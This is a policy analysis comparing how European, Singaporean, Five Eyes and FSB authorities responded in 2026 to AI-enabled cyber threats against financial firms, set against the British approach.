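Staff who are writing a plan have less time to fix flaws, so the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and was willing to consider changes to inspections case by case. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) says the aim was to give banks more time to deal with the new threat. The British authorities offered no such relief in their statement.

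Buch also wanted banks to improve their AI-enabled defences, but they could not use some of the best tools. Restrictions on models such as Mythos still excluded euro-area banks when she wrote, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for risks to the EU's whole financial system, published a warning on the same day as Buch's letter. The ESRB's *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) said that the models were "now rivalling leading human experts" and could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. This claim was bolder than the British comparison with a skilled practitioner, and it went beyond AISI's tests at the time, which had no active defenders.

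The most useful part of the ESRB's non-binding warning is about unequal access to models. The ESRB wanted measures to get new models to the EU, but feared that access for only some countries or some kinds of institution would split the EU's single financial market. If French banks could use the best model to search their code for security flaws and Portuguese banks couldn't, customers and investors might see Portuguese banks as less safe.

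On 31 July the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets (the ESAs) addressed a much wider group, all the financial firms that DORA covers. In *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), they "encourage" firms to adjust their controls and say their list of examples adds no requirements. They also give small firms more help than the British statement does, because many of the examples range from a basic measure to an advanced one. In the example on development and day-to-day operations, a small firm might start with automated scanning and patch management, while a large bank would build security checks into every stage of writing software.

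One of their examples is extending automated patching to back-up and disaster-recovery systems. Firms may leave these until last because customers don't use them, but an attacker who gets into an unpatched back-up can destroy the firm's means of recovery.

The ESAs pointed to the EU's AI Act, which already requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. They asked AI developers for nothing new. Britain had no comparable law when its authorities issued their statement.

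### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, sent an advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April, four weeks before the British statement. Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026) says the MAS was responding to Mythos and to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an OpenAI model adapted for defensive work. The MAS expected other companies to produce similar models and warned that access might not stay restricted.

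The MAS also met the chief executives of major financial institutions, as Oh (2026) reported in *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* on 6 May. Singapore's cyber security agency urged the owners of critical systems to commission a review by their boards. On 28 July the MAS and the banks' association set up a taskforce of specialists in cyber security, resilience and AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience* (2026). The taskforce's role is similar to CMORG's.

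The advisory is guidance, but Singapore's binding rules for banks are stricter than Britain's in one respect. The MAS limits unplanned downtime of each of a bank's critical systems to four hours in any 12 months. If a faulty patch stopped bill payments for five hours, a bank in Singapore could break that rule, while a British bank that chose a 24-hour tolerance would still be within its own limit. A bank in Singapore therefore has a stronger reason to test its patches, but it may also be more reluctant to take a system offline to protect it.

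### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States issued a joint call to action. Richard Horne of the NCSC signed for Britain. They addressed leaders in every industry, which includes the supermarket chains that the British financial authorities had left out.

The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, though this was a forecast and not a deadline for companies to act. The forecast held up well on the models' abilities, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's Zero Energy range less than five months later.

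In a statement with no legal force, the agencies recommended exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with unsupported technology, tightening access and preparing for incidents. They admitted that none of this was new. They also called on technology suppliers to act and said products must be secure by design, but they didn't ask AI companies to test their models or delay releasing them.

### The Financial Stability Board and the G7

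The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. It can make recommendations, but its members have to put them into effect at home.

On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI and asked for comments by 22 July. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the practices cover how boards govern AI and how firms manage it from development to use. Only the last two deal with cyber security, technology and suppliers, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*. The consultation is mainly about a bank's own AI, such as a model that assesses loans, so it does little about criminals who use AI against the bank.

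Andrew Bailey addressed that danger as chair of the FSB, in a two-page letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. The FSB published it on 31 August. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) and other news reports described AI cyber risk as the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. In the press release (FSB, 2026), however, the phrase comes straight after a sentence about the various dangers of frontier AI, so Bailey probably meant that cyber risk was the most immediate of those. The letter also warned of fragile government debt markets, heavy borrowing by investors and high prices for AI-related shares, and it's not obvious that he ranked cyber attacks above all of them.

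Bailey asked for more in this letter than he and his colleagues had in May. He wanted governments to support the safe and responsible release of models "as a priority", and said many countries had no safeguards for developing and releasing them. He still didn't ask developers for anything directly, but the governments he was asking had the power to regulate them.

He repeated that financial firms should be able to rebuild systems from bare metal. Martin illustrates the need with a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on hard drives across financial infrastructure. Recovery could take years, and people rush to withdraw money because they no longer trust their balances. This is a worst case, and firms with clean copies of their data should recover much sooner.

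The FSB said it was considering what steps it could take. The G7 Cyber Expert Group for finance, which the Bank of England and the US Treasury co-chair, published a statement on AI and cyber security in 2025 that set no regulatory expectations. The group's most practical work has been to rehearse a joint response to a large attack, as it did in 2024. A similar exercise with a frontier AI scenario would test whether authorities can agree quickly on what to tell banks that operate in several countries.

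### Why national action has limits

Bailey wrote in his letter that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). Large suppliers are one reason, since British and EU authorities each oversee the cloud services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide to financial firms. The EU's overseers have asked their designated suppliers how they are managing the new risks, and will use the answers to plan inspections for 2027. But British and EU overseers deal mainly with the suppliers' European subsidiaries, while the American parent companies largely decide how to build and patch the services. If the overseers ask for different tests before the same patch goes out, they could delay it for everyone.

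Banking groups also operate across borders. Santander's British bank received the joint statement, which has no deadline, while its Spanish parent had to send the ECB a plan. The two may share software and suppliers, so a weakness in one could let an attacker reach the other. Neither supervisor is responsible for the whole group's defences.

The models are even harder for one country to control. If Britain banned the release of dangerous models, criminals there could still download an open-weight model from abroad. And a country that relies on foreign models for defence can lose access to them without any say, as Britain did in June. The ESRB called this reliance a strategic dependency. It proposed timely access for the whole EU as a remedy, but American companies and the US government would have to agree.

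### What this says about the British approach

The table compares the main responses.

| Response (2026) | Addressed to | Legal force | Deadline for firms | Requests to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15 May | All regulated financial firms and FMIs | No new duties | None | None |
| US order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Binds agencies | None | Voluntary early access |
| ECB letter, 7 July | Largest euro-area banks | Request based on existing law | Plan by 31 October | None |
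| ESAs, 31 July | EU financial firms | No new duties | None | None; AI Act already applies |
| Singapore, 17 April | All financial institutions | Advisory | None known | None known |
| Five Eyes, 22 June | Leaders in all industries | None | None | General call to technology suppliers |
| FSB letter, 31 August | G20 governments | None | None | Governments to support safe release |

Britain's use of guidance was typical, as none of these authorities wrote new rules for banks in response to Mythos. The British warning came out more than seven weeks before the ECB's letter.

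The ECB showed that guidance can come with a deadline. A deadline for a plan wouldn't go out of date as a fixed patching time might, because each bank can choose and revise its own patching times. AI hasn't made Singapore's fixed four-hour limit obsolete either, because the limit is based on harm to customers, not on the method of attack.

The number of firms is a better defence of the British choice. The ECB wrote to about 110 banks that it already supervises closely, while the FCA alone regulates hundreds of times as many firms and couldn't read a plan from each. The British authorities could still have sent everyone the same statement and asked only the largest few hundred for plans. Supervisors may have asked for plans privately, but the public has no way of knowing.

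A bank can also meet the deadline for a plan without fixing any flaws. The ECB's approach is still better, mainly because a supervisor can return in six months and ask why the work is late. A British supervisor can ask a similar question only after getting the bank to commit to dates.

The British authorities asked nothing of AI developers, which is harder to excuse. The Bank of England and the FCA don't regulate those companies, but the Treasury, a government department that also signed the statement, could at least have asked them to give British banks early access to their models for defence. American officials were already discussing access with developers, and in August Bailey himself asked governments to do more about how companies release their models.
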